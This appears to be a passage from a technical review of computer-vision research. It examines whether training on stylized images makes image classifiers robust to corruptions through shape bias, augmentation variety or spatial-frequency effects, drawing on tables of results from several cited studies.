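The most relevant case for stylization is a network that Geirhos and colleagues trained first on photographs and stylized images together, then on photographs alone. Gavrikov and Keuper measured its shape bias at both stages. Joint training raised shape bias from 21% to about a third, and further training on photographs brought it back to about 20%.

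Over the same stages, accuracy on corrupted photographs rose from 41.1% to 46.9% and then fell to 43.6%. Of the jointly trained network's 5.8-point gain, 3.4 points disappeared along with the extra shape bias, and 2.4 remained after shape bias had returned to its ordinary level. About 0.6 of those remaining points match an improvement in clean accuracy. The rest is a small benefit of stylized training that a higher shape bias can't explain. The jointly trained network is less robust than the AugMix and PixMix networks, although its shape bias is a little higher than theirs.

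## Which part of stylization does the work

Stylization changes several properties of a photograph at once, and the networks that apply the style also add distortions. Any of these changes could make a classifier more robust. Researchers have varied several of them separately, which helps narrow down the cause even when they didn't measure how much the classifier relied on shape.

### How strongly and how often to stylize

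Siedel and colleagues combined stylization with synthetic images, made by a generative model to resemble the training data. They used small pictures from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Each training batch mixed original and synthetic pictures in a fixed proportion. They enlarged some of each kind to 224 pixels to improve the result, then used AdaIN to give them the style of a random painting. Most pictures also went through TrivialAugment, which makes simple, randomly chosen changes to colour or geometry.

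On original pictures, full strength ($\alpha=1$) gave the best clean accuracy and the best robustness. On synthetic pictures, stronger stylization kept improving robustness but eventually lowered clean accuracy, so Siedel and colleagues draw a random strength between 0.1 and 1.0 for each picture. They contrast their result for original pictures with *Style Augmentation* (Jackson, Atapour-Abarghouei and colleagues, 2018), where half strength worked best. That earlier work did not test common corruptions, so we can infer little about robustness from the disagreement.

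The best share of stylized pictures also depends on the goal, and is generally higher for robustness than for clean accuracy. When 70% of the CIFAR-100 training pictures were synthetic, clean accuracy peaked with 40% of those stylized and robustness with 50%. When a network trained only on synthetic TinyImageNet pictures, the best share was 80% for clean accuracy and 100% for robustness. With equal numbers of original and synthetic pictures, stylizing more of the synthetic ones than of the originals generally worked better.

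These results also show that closeness to real photographs is by itself a poor guide to how much training pictures improve robustness, though it may still matter. Siedel and colleagues measured closeness by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features of two sets of pictures and is lower when they are more alike. Stylizing 50% of the synthetic CIFAR-100 pictures raised the distance from 3.3 to 13.1, yet gave the best robustness. On TinyImageNet, the most robust network trained on the pictures farthest from the originals.

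The next table shows what each ingredient adds. The columns marked "-C" give accuracy on corrupted pictures.

| Added to training | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.4% | 48.8% | 62.0% | 24.6% |
| Stylization | 78.9% | 62.3% | 64.2% | 34.8% |
| TrivialAugment | 81.9% | 65.9% | 68.0% | 39.4% |
| Stylization, TrivialAugment | 82.1% | 70.1% | 68.1% | 44.4% |
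| Synthetic images | 80.3% | 52.0% | 73.4% | 33.7% |
| Synthetic images, stylization | 81.3% | 63.7% | 73.1% | 39.2% |
| Synthetic images, TrivialAugment | 82.3% | 67.1% | 73.7% | 45.6% |
| All three | 82.4% | 71.6% | 73.1% | 48.0% |

Stylization improves robustness in every combination, but its benefit overlaps with those of TrivialAugment and synthetic images. On CIFAR-100-C, it adds 13.4 points by itself and only 4.2 on top of TrivialAugment, which suggests that much of its benefit is not specific to style. On TinyImageNet-C, stylization adds 10.2 points and synthetic images add 9.1, but together they add only 14.6.

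Only some other augmentations combine well with the full pipeline. Adding noise and blanking out random rectangles raised accuracy by 1.0 point on CIFAR-10-C and 2.2 points on CIFAR-100-C, but lowered it by 0.8 points on TinyImageNet-C. Adding Mixup and CutMix together lowered accuracy on all three datasets, by up to 2.7 points. The consistency loss from AugMix made little difference on CIFAR-10-C and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points on TinyImageNet-C.

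After 600 passes over the data, the best versions reached 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C. For TinyImageNet-C, the abstract gives 50.86% and the results table gives 50.15%. NoisyMix, a strong competing method that combines AugMix with noise and mixed features, reached 92.8%, 72.8% and 41.3% on the same three benchmarks after equally long training.

Siedel and colleagues stylize synthetic pictures because they suppose that these show objects with good shapes but flawed textures. Stylization would then hide the flaws, so the network would learn from the shapes. Their results don't test this, because they did not measure how much any network relies on shape. The closest evidence is that synthetic pictures benefit from more stylization than original ones. That would make sense if real textures were worth keeping and synthetic ones were not, but also if synthetic pictures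 were less varied.

Measuring how much the eight networks in the table rely on shape would test whether that reliance explains their gains in robustness. TrivialAugment alone makes a network more robust than stylization alone does. If shape explained both gains, TrivialAugment should also increase reliance on shape more than stylization does.

### Fresh styles and varied styles

Stylized-ImageNet contains one fixed stylized version of each photograph. In *StyleAugment*, Chun and Park (2021) instead restyle each training image every time it is used, taking the style from another photograph in the same batch. They trained a ResNet-18 on nine broad classes of ImageNet images and tested it on 20 corruptions.

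| Training | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 90.8% | 54.2% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 88.4% | 61.1% |
| Fresh styles from the batch | 93.8% | 65.3% |

Fresh styles beat the fixed copy by 4.2 points on corrupted pictures and by 5.4 on clean ones, so they may have improved accuracy in general rather than robustness in particular. The fresh styles also came from photographs instead of paintings, and Chun and Park took the Stylized-ImageNet network from an earlier study. A fair comparison would use the same paintings and training schedule and change only whether each photograph gets a new style on every pass. Siedel and colleagues also use fresh styles, but don't compare them with a fixed copy.

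There is better evidence that the choice of style matters. In *What Can Style Transfer and Paintings Do For Model Robustness?*, Lin, van Zuijlen and colleagues (2020) restyled photographs using other photographs, drawn either from any class or only from the same class. Same-class styles generally improved robustness less. They conclude that styles need to be diverse relative to the picture being restyled.

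The shape explanation also predicts this result. If a picture of a dog is given the fur of another dog, its texture still indicates a dog, so training wouldn't teach the network to stop using texture. One could separate the explanations by taking every style from a single unrelated class, such as clocks. Texture would then be useless for identifying the class, but the styles would vary little.

A larger change of style does not necessarily improve robustness more. Lin and colleagues found that a stylization method called ETNet moved a picture's style statistics further than AdaIN did (2.33 versus 1.58 on average), but AdaIN improved robustness more.

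Chun and Park also tried giving each picture a mixture of two labels, one from the photograph that supplied its content and one from the photograph that supplied its style. Accuracy on corrupted images fell from 65.3% to 62.0%, although accuracy on clean images rose slightly. This is evidence against the idea that rewarding texture as well as shape makes a network more robust.

### Several styles in one picture

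Hamscher and colleagues varied the number of styles in a picture and the share of the picture they cover. They placed random points on a street scene and assigned each pixel to its nearest point, which divided the scene into irregular patches called Voronoi cells. Each cell had a set probability of receiving the style of a painting, so a car could be half in watercolour and half in oils, with a border between the two unrelated to the car's outline.

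Their shape score compares how well a network labels two kinds of altered scene. A smoothing filter that preserves edges removes most of the texture from one kind. In the other, shuffling the cells destroys the layout but leaves the texture. Performance on each is the mean intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between predicted and true regions averaged over the classes:

$$\mathrm{CDSB}=\frac{\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{shape}}/S}{\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{shape}}/S+\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{texture}}/T}$$

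The constants $S$ and $T$ are typical results on the two kinds of scene, and they correct for one kind being harder than the other. A higher score means more reliance on shape. The table gives results for the convolutional network.

| Training scenes | Shape score | Clean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.48 | 74.4 |
| One style for the whole scene | 0.77 | 59.9 |
| 4 cells, all stylized | 0.79 | 63.1 |
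| 16 cells, all stylized | 0.79 | 63.4 |
| 32 cells, all stylized | 0.79 | 63.1 |
| 16 cells, 75% stylized | 0.68 | 66.2 |
| 16 cells, 50% stylized | 0.66 | 71.1 |
| 16 cells, 25% stylized | 0.61 | 71.9 |

The networks rank differently on robustness than on shape score. Using one style per scene added little or no robustness. All three partly stylized versions had lower shape scores than that version but were clearly more robust than the ordinary network. The version with 75% of 16 cells stylized was also more robust than the one with four fully stylized cells, which had a shape score of 0.79. If shape caused the robustness, these rankings should be reversed.

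The robustness score is relative to clean performance, but that can't explain these rankings, because the partly stylized networks did better on clean scenes. The main improvement also holds in absolute terms. The ordinary network keeps 27.08% of its clean IoU of 74.4, or about 20, while the network with 16 stylized cells keeps 53.91% of 63.4, or about 34. The transformer keeps an IoU of about 22 with ordinary training and about 34 with four stylized cells.

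Hamscher and colleagues also trained networks on scenes whose texture had been removed by the smoothing filter. This raised the convolutional network's shape score to at least 0.84, partly because the shape test uses the same filter, but made the network only slightly more robust. The small gain in robustness resembles the result for edge maps, where removing texture without adding varied styles also did little.

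More cells may help by supplying more styles. The training set has 2,975 scenes, each with one fixed repainting, so one style per scene provides at most 2,975 styles, while 16 cells per scene provide up to 47,600. Giving each whole scene a new style on every training pass would show whether the benefit comes from the number of styles or from mixing them within a scene. More styles aren't always better, though, since the transformer was most robust with one or four cells.

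### Changing style inside the network

Style can also change inside the classifier, with no repainted pictures at all. AdaIN treats style as the mean and spread of each feature map, so a classifier can alter those two numbers in its own feature maps during training. Mummadi and colleagues replace them with random values, a method they call style randomization:

$$\hat{X}_i=\hat{\sigma}_i\,\frac{X_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}+\hat{\mu}_i,\qquad \hat{\sigma}_i\sim U(0.1,1),\quad \hat{\mu}_i\sim U(-1,1)$$

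Here $X_i$ is a feature map with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and $U$ means that every value in the range is equally likely. For example, a map with the values 2, 4, 4, 2 has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. If the random draws are $\hat{\sigma}_i=0.5$ and $\hat{\mu}_i=0.2$, the new values are −0.3, 0.7, 0.7, −0.3. The pattern across positions stays the same, but the map's overall level and contrast no longer carry information about the picture.

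This method raised shape answers from 63 to 86 out of 400 in a network that trains only on photographs. The network's accuracy on photographs cut into 16 shuffled pieces fell from 67% to 42%, another sign that it relied more on layout. The method also seems to raise mCA by about 5 points, based on the scores given earlier, compared with 13 for stylized photographs, and it needs no paintings or decoder. Since reliance on shape and robustness both rose, these results don't distinguish between the explanations.

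In *CrossNorm and SelfNorm for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) swapped the means and spreads of feature maps during training instead of drawing them at random. On a ResNet-50, this lowered mCE from 80.6 to 75.1, about three quarters of the improvement from training with Stylized-ImageNet, which lowered it to 73.3. Clean error fell slightly, from 23.9% to 23.3%, whereas stylized training raised it to 27.2%. They did not measure shape bias.

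A similar method suggests that a network can gain this robustness without losing its ability to use texture. In *Permuted AdaIN*, Nuriel, Benaim and Wolf (2020) occasionally swap feature statistics between pictures in a batch. This improved accuracy on ImageNet-C and produced features that were better for recognising textures, without worsening the network's representation of shape. They argue that the swap makes a network ignore the picture's overall properties, such as brightness and colour, while leaving fine detail intact. On that account, the network stops relying on overall appearance, which the usual contrast between shape and texture leaves out.

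### Retraining only the scale and shift

Mummadi and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary network already has the features it needs to handle corrupted photographs. They again kept the filters fixed and retrained only the scales and shifts in the normalization layers, this time on corrupted photographs instead of stylized images. They retrained a separate copy of the network for each type of corruption. The table gives accuracy on corrupted photographs before and after this retraining.

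| Corruption | Photo network, before | Photo network, after | Edge network, before | Edge network, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 42.96% | 77.3% | 44.48% | 71.74% |
| Speckle noise | 61.28% | 82.7% | 67.76% | 80.18% |
| Frost | 66.62% | 81.02% | 61.04% | 73.7% |
| Pixelation | 78.54% | 87.02% | 70.94% | 74.78% |

The photo network gained 34 points on blur without learning any new filters. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that ordinary training learns both robust and shape-based features but gives them little weight. For example, a filter that detects broad contours may respond only faintly to a blurred teapot, and a larger scale would give that response more weight.

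This doesn't make the network robust to corruptions it wasn't trained on, since each copy was tested on the same kind of corruption it was trained on. "Already has" is also a little too strong for the deeper layers. The network sets negative responses to zero, so a different shift changes which responses get through, and later filters may then receive new combinations of signals.

After retraining, the photo network did better than the edge network on all four corruptions, even speckle noise, where it had done worse before. The edge network's features are apparently less useful for corrupted pictures, even though it relies on shape. This counts against the shape explanation, though the edge network's colourless first filters may partly explain the result.

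Stylized training may work similarly, by giving more weight to features that ordinary training neglects. Mummadi and colleagues give no corruption scores for the network in which they retrained only the scales and shifts on stylized pictures. If that network were nearly as robust as one trained fully on stylized pictures, stylization would not need to teach a network new shape detectors to make it more robust.

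### What the encoder and decoder add

AdaIN's encoder and decoder can blur a picture's edges and leave faint patterns. Training on such pictures might make a network tolerate damage regardless of the style. Chun and Park replaced AdaIN's encoder and decoder with those of WCT², a method that transfers colour and lighting but preserves edges. Accuracy on corrupted pictures fell from 65.3% to 57.0%, not far above the 54.2% from ordinary training, while clean accuracy rose slightly. Changing colour and lighting alone evidently brought little benefit. But the replacement removed both AdaIN's new textures and its damage to the picture, so either could explain the 8.3-point drop.

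Lin and colleagues found that nearly all the protection against noise from SACL, a stylization method that trains a separate network for each artist, came from fine traces the networks left in the pictures, which people hardly notice. They removed the finest detail from the stylized pictures, which still looked the same at a glance. In a test of recognising materials such as wood and glass, accuracy on noisy pictures was 43.7% with ordinary training, 61.9% with stylized pictures and 45.8% with the filtered ones. Filtering barely changed accuracy on blur, weather and digital corruptions.

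On a second set of pictures, of objects such as giraffes, filtering removed only about a third of the gain in robustness to noise. SACL also differs from AdaIN, which gave much less protection against noise in both tests. The result therefore can't be applied directly to Stylized-ImageNet, but it shows that visible brushwork isn't always the source of the robustness. Another stylizing network tested improved robustness almost regardless of which style image it received, perhaps because its decoder adds painting-like patterns to every image.

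The obvious control is to train on images that pass through AdaIN's encoder and decoder with no change of style ($\alpha=0$). None of these studies reports corruption scores for such a network. Siedel and colleagues describe this setting and tune the stylization strength, but the baseline they plot uses no stylization, so its images don't pass through the encoder and decoder. DeepAugment can't serve as this control because it deliberately perturbs the networks that its images pass through.

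The control would train three networks on the same schedule: one on photographs alone, one on photographs and their reconstructions, and one on photographs and fully stylized copies. If their mCA scores were 40%, 43% and 46%, half of the gain would come from passing images through the encoder and decoder, and half from changing their style. Reconstructions keep each object's colours and most of its texture, so a network trained on them can still rely largely on texture instead of shape. A large gain from reconstructions would therefore be hard to explain by a shift to shape, while no gain would rule out the decoder's damage by itself as the cause.

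## Which corruptions improve, and whether spatial frequency explains it

Lin and colleagues filtered fine traces out of their stylized images. Those traces had protected mainly against noise, so stylized training may help with different corruptions for different reasons. An average over all fifteen corruptions would hide this.

Corruptions differ in the spatial frequencies they affect. Spatial frequency is how many times a pattern goes from light to dark and back across a picture. A wall that is bright on one side and dim on the other has a low frequency, while fur, film grain and sharp edges contain high ones. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the highest possible frequency is 112 cycles, where columns of light and dark pixels alternate. The Fourier transform breaks a picture into wave patterns and gives the strength of each, so researchers can see which frequencies a corruption changes.

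### Errors on the fifteen corruptions

The table gives Geirhos and colleagues' results for a ResNet-50 trained in four ways. The figures are errors scaled by AlexNet's, as in the mCE, so lower is better.

| Group | Corruption | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet | Both together | Both, then ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian | 79.8 | 71.2 | 66.2 | 75.9 |
| | Shot | 81.6 | 73.3 | 66.8 | 77.0 |
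| | Impulse | 82.6 | 72.1 | 68.1 | 77.5 |
| Blur | Defocus | 74.7 | 88.8 | 69.6 | 71.7 |
| | Glass | 88.6 | 85.0 | 81.9 | 86.0 |
| | Motion | 78.0 | 79.7 | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| | Zoom | 79.9 | 90.9 | 80.5 | 79.7 |
| Weather | Snow | 77.8 | 71.8 | 68.0 | 74.5 |
| | Frost | 74.8 | 74.4 | 70.6 | 72.3 |
| | Fog | 66.1 | 66.0 | 64.7 | 66.2 |
| | Brightness | 56.6 | 79.0 | 57.8 | 55.7 |
| Digital | Contrast | 71.4 | 63.6 | 66.4 | 67.6 |
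| | Elastic | 84.8 | 81.1 | 78.2 | 80.8 |
| | Pixelation | 76.9 | 72.9 | 61.9 | 75.0 |
| | JPEG | 76.8 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 73.2 |

Training on stylized images alone lowers the error by 8 to 11 points on noise and by 7.8 on reduced contrast. It raises the error by 11 to 22 points on defocus blur, zoom blur, brightness and JPEG compression. Joint training lowers the error on thirteen corruptions, all except zoom blur and brightness. The error falls by about 14 points on noise and 15 on pixelation, but by only 4.2 on frost and 1.4 on fog.

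Further training on photographs removes about two thirds of the gain on noise and nearly all of the gain on pixelation, but leaves 3.8 of the 5 points gained on contrast. This may be because stylized training teaches a network more than one thing, and some of it lasts longer than the rest.

The network trained only on stylized images does worse on some corruptions only because its accuracy on photographs is poor in general. When the scores are converted using AlexNet's published error rates, this network keeps 92% of its clean accuracy on brightened pictures, compared with 89% for the ordinary network. The figures are 76% and 70% on JPEG compression, and 62% and 51% on motion blur. The stylized network keeps a smaller share than the ordinary one only on defocus blur (45% against 51%) and zoom blur (46% against 48%).

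### Blur as a test of the shape explanation

Geirhos and colleagues saw the same weakness in their distortion tests. The network trained on stylized images did worse than the one trained on ordinary images only on low-pass filtering, which blurs a picture by removing its high frequencies. They suggest that paintings may give the training images too much high-frequency content, and that the network relies on sharp edges.

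This fits poorly with the claim that shape survives corruption. Blur wipes out a cat's fur and leaves its rough outline, so a network that relies on outlines should have its greatest advantage on blurred images. The suggestion that the network needs sharp edges would explain why it doesn't, but it also changes the claim, because the network would then rely on fine contours, which are about as easy to destroy as texture.

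Lowering contrast weakens contours and textures alike, so the shape explanation gives no particular reason to expect better accuracy on low-contrast images. The augmentation explanation does predict an improvement, because AdaIN replaces the standard deviation of every feature and so varies contrast from picture to picture. Accuracy on noise and snow improves as the shape explanation predicts.

Joint training on stylized images and photographs lowers the error on three of the four blurs, so stylization does not have to harm performance on blur. Mummadi and colleagues also found that training on both considerably improved performance on Gaussian blur. Training on photographs presumably preserves a network's ability to use the broad, soft features that remain after blurring.

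### What each corruption does to the frequencies

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, set out to explain a trade-off. Training with Gaussian noise makes networks better at handling noise and many blurs but worse at fog and low contrast. They subtracted each original picture $X$ from its corrupted version $C(X)$ and measured how much of the difference lies at high frequencies:

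$$\text{high-frequency share}=\frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2}$$

Here $H$ is a filter that keeps only the high frequencies. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, while natural images are strongest at low ones, so the noise is a high-frequency corruption relative to the images. Many blurs also change mainly the high frequencies, while fog and reduced contrast change mainly the low ones.

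They then added one wave pattern at a time to the test pictures, always at the same strength, and recorded the errors. The ordinary network was vulnerable to all but the lowest frequencies. Training with noise protected it against high frequencies but made it somewhat more vulnerable to the lowest ones.

For a more direct test, they filtered a ResNet-50's input images during both training and testing, so that it received only low frequencies or only higher ones. The next table shows how many points of accuracy each network gained or lost relative to an ordinary one. The last two columns are converted from Geirhos and colleagues' scores, which come from a different baseline and different test software, so only the larger differences mean much.

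| Test pictures | Low frequencies only | Higher frequencies only | Gaussian noise training | Stylized images alone | Photographs and stylized images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −5 | −1 | −2 | −16 | −2 |
| Gaussian noise | +4 | −5 | +25 | +8 | +12 |
| Defocus blur | +8 | −6 | +3 | −12 | +4 |
| Glass blur | +18 | −7 | +10 | +3 | +6 |
| Zoom blur | +5 | −8 | 0 | −9 | 0 |
| Pixelation | +10 | −6 | +3 | +3 | +11 |
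| Fog | −17 | +7 | −10 | 0 | +1 |
| Contrast | −10 | +5 | −9 | +7 | +4 |

The two filters have opposite effects on every corruption in the table, and training with noise mostly resembles the low-frequency filter. Stylized training fits neither pattern. The network trained on stylized images alone improves on contrast and gets worse on defocus and zoom blur, like the network limited to higher frequencies, but it improves on noise, while the higher-frequency network gets worse. Joint training improves both noise and contrast, which a simple shift towards low or high frequencies can't do.

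AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image operations, is a closer match to stylization. Yin and colleagues removed its contrast and brightness operations and trained a ResNet-50 with the rest. Accuracy rose from 44.9% to 58.0% on Gaussian noise, from 57.2% to 65.3% on fog and from 44.5% to 56.6% on low contrast. Only zoom blur got worse among the twelve corruptions they tested on ImageNet, and it is also one of the two exceptions for joint stylized training. They conclude that more varied augmentation can avoid the trade-off between high and low frequencies. Stylization seems to be similarly varied.

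### Which frequencies a stylized network uses

Two studies measured which frequencies networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet rely on, and they appear to disagree. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper removed high frequencies from the test pictures with four filters of different strength, then divided the average accuracy on the filtered pictures by the accuracy on the originals. This ratio was 0.63 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and only 0.56 for the one trained on stylized images alone, although the latter had a far higher shape bias. The network trained on stylized images was much better than the ordinary one at recognising pictures that contained middle frequencies.

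Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, instead found that training on Stylized-ImageNet makes a network more sensitive to low frequencies. They calculated how the network's loss would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, took the Fourier transform of the result, and added up its power $P(u,v)$ in rings around the centre, where the lowest frequencies lie:

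$$P_k=\frac{1}{P_{\text{total}}}\sum_{r(u,v)=k}P(u,v)$$

$P_k$ is the share of the network's sensitivity that belongs to frequency $k$, and $r(u,v)$ is the distance from the centre.

The two results are compatible. A network trained on stylized images might tolerate small disturbances in fine detail, which would help against noise, but still need some of that detail to be present, which would explain its trouble with blur. Neither study tested this explanation.

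Krishnamachari and colleagues also controlled frequency sensitivity directly, by penalizing the model during training when too much of its sensitivity lay outside a chosen frequency band. This method adds no stylized or corrupted images to the training data, so it separates the effect of frequency from that of augmentation better than most experiments do. The researchers trained ResNet-50s on 25 ImageNet classes and tested them on mild corruptions other than noise.

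| Training | Clean | Defocus blur | Zoom blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6% | 59.2% | 69.8% | 44.6% | 40.9% |
| Sensitive to low frequencies | 83.8% | 71.5% | 76.4% | 46.7% | 46.6% |
| Sensitive to all frequencies | 88.5% | 65.8% | 73.9% | 59.7% | 53.0% |

The low-frequency network gained 12 points on defocus blur and lost slightly on clean pictures. On CIFAR-10, the same penalty made a network depend more on the arrangement of a picture's parts. When the researchers cut pictures into four pieces and shuffled them, this network kept about half of its accuracy, while an ordinary network kept 70%. The original shape argument describes this kind of network, which uses coarse layout and performs well on blur. The network with a shape bias of 81% performs badly on blur, so a high shape bias score evidently doesn't guarantee that kind of reliance on shape.

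The network with sensitivity spread over all frequencies did better on fog and contrast, though its higher clean accuracy accounts for some of that. This result also fits Gavrikov and Keuper's finding that, across their 48 ResNet-50s, reliance on low frequencies had no meaningful correlation with robustness to corruption, while some ability to use high frequencies was associated with greater robustness. The benefit levelled off quickly, and even the best network recognised only 9% of pictures from high frequencies alone.

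Spatial frequency may also explain part of what shape bias measures. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues added noise to grey, low-contrast pictures in one narrow band of frequencies at a time. For 14 people, only noise within a band one octave wide (from one frequency to twice that frequency) interfered with recognition. For 76 networks, the band was two to four times as wide. The band's width and centre, together with the network's peak sensitivity to noise, accounted for 51% of the variation in shape bias. However, the networks had many different architectures, and Gavrikov and Keuper found that many such correlations disappear when the architecture is the same.

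*Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (2025) also finds that shape scores do not always predict robustness to changes in spatial frequency. It compares ways of predicting robustness from a network's accuracy on pictures that contain mainly shape or mainly texture. Predictions based on separate shape and texture pictures worked for high-pass filtering, which leaves only fine detail, but predictions based on one kind of cue-conflict picture, made with a filter that smooths surfaces and keeps edges, did not.

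### Augmentations that resemble the test

Frequency is only one way in which a training image can resemble a corrupted one. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured resemblance more generally. They took a network trained on ordinary pictures and recorded how much an alteration $t$ changes its final features $\hat f$, averaged over pictures $x$. They then compared a corruption $c$ with a large sample $A$ of the alterations that an augmentation method can produce, and kept only the distance to the nearest one:

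$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big],\qquad \text{distance}=\min_{a\in A}\big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\rVert$$

If a method's three alterations lie at distances of 9, 7 and 2 from motion blur, the method's distance is 2. The minimum is used because a network can learn from rare examples. When a network was trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its errors on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained that noise.

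They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with all 512 combinations of nine simple operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. It reached 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur but was only 0.27 for brightness. The resemblances can be easy to miss. Solarizing, which inverts bright pixels, adds bright specks to a picture much as impulse noise does, and overlaying shifted copies of a picture looks like motion blur.

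This further weakens the argument of Geirhos and colleagues that such a broad improvement is evidence of reliance on shape. Leaving the exact test corruptions out of the training images isn't enough to show that shape is responsible if a network responds to brushwork much as it does to noise. But Mintun and colleagues did not calculate the distance for Stylized-ImageNet, and they say that their measure does not cover methods as complicated as style transfer. It is therefore still unknown whether stylized images resemble the corruptions they help with most.

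### Stylized training on unfamiliar corruptions

If an augmentation helps because it resembles the test corruptions, it should help less on corruptions unlike the usual ones. To build ImageNet-C̄ ("C-bar"), Mintun and colleagues made 30 new corruptions and selected the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C. They chose severities at which an ordinary network makes about as many errors as it does on ImageNet-C. The table shows how many points each method takes off the error rate on the two benchmarks. The stylized network trained jointly on photographs and stylized images, and its scores are averages over five runs, each with a newly stylized copy of ImageNet.

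| Training | Reduction on ImageNet-C | Reduction on ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs and stylized images | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Noise in square patches | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Adversarial noise (3×3) | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 |

Stylized training keeps only a third of its benefit on Mintun and colleagues' ten corruptions. Most of that third comes from one corruption, blue sample noise, where error falls from 68.6% to 54.7%. Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that this corruption is conceptually similar to impulse noise and that their measure may have wrongly rated it as different. The average gain on the other nine is about 0.6 points. Stylized training also reduces error on single-frequency waves (79.0% to 69.2%) and concentric waves (84.7% to 79.6%), but it slightly raises error on six of the ten, including checkerboard patterns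 and two kinds of sparkle.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that stylized training gives a network a stable, general cue. A checkerboard or scattered sparkles leave much of an object's outline visible, so a network that relied on outlines should have improved at least somewhat. Mintun and colleagues suggest that stylization mainly varies texture and so helps mostly with high-frequency corruptions, of which the new benchmark has fewer. Error rises slightly on brown noise and Perlin noise, which are strongest at low frequencies. That is consistent with their suggestion, but the large improvement on reduced contrast in ImageNet-C is not.

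Siedel and colleagues tested their full pipeline of stylization, synthetic images and TrivialAugment on similar sets of unfamiliar corruptions. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy by 23.0 points on the usual corruptions and 15.0 points on the unfamiliar ones. On TinyImageNet, the gains were 24.6 and 13.7 points. A broader mixture seems to help more on unfamiliar corruptions than stylization alone, but they give no score for stylization alone on those corruptions.

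### Frequency within the augmentation account

The frequency explanation is better understood as a more precise version of the augmentation explanation than as a rival to it. Knowing only that the training images are varied isn't enough to predict which corruptions should improve. Frequency is one specific property that can vary across those images, and the frequency explanation correctly predicts that training with noise will make a classifier more robust to blur but less robust to fog.

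Spatial frequency is still not precise enough to explain which corruptions improve. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same strength at each frequency as fog, accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. The noise matched fog's frequencies but did not look like fog, which covers the picture in a smooth haze. They suspect that low frequencies are a special case, because natural pictures carry so much of their information there that a network can't easily learn to ignore them.

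Krishnamachari and colleagues used a frequency penalty to make networks more robust to blur without adding any altered pictures. This is the main evidence that the frequencies a network uses can affect its robustness, however it came to use them. Augmentation may be one way to change those frequencies. To test whether stylization does this, one could train a network on images that combine the low frequencies of a photograph with the high frequencies of its stylized copy, and train another on the reverse. If stylizing the high frequencies protected mainly against noise, and stylizing the low frequencies mainly against changes in contrast, frequency would explain much of why robustness improves more on some ImageNet-C corruptions than on others. If stylizing either range alone gave most of the benefit against both, the variety of the pictures would matter more than the frequencies at which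 they vary.
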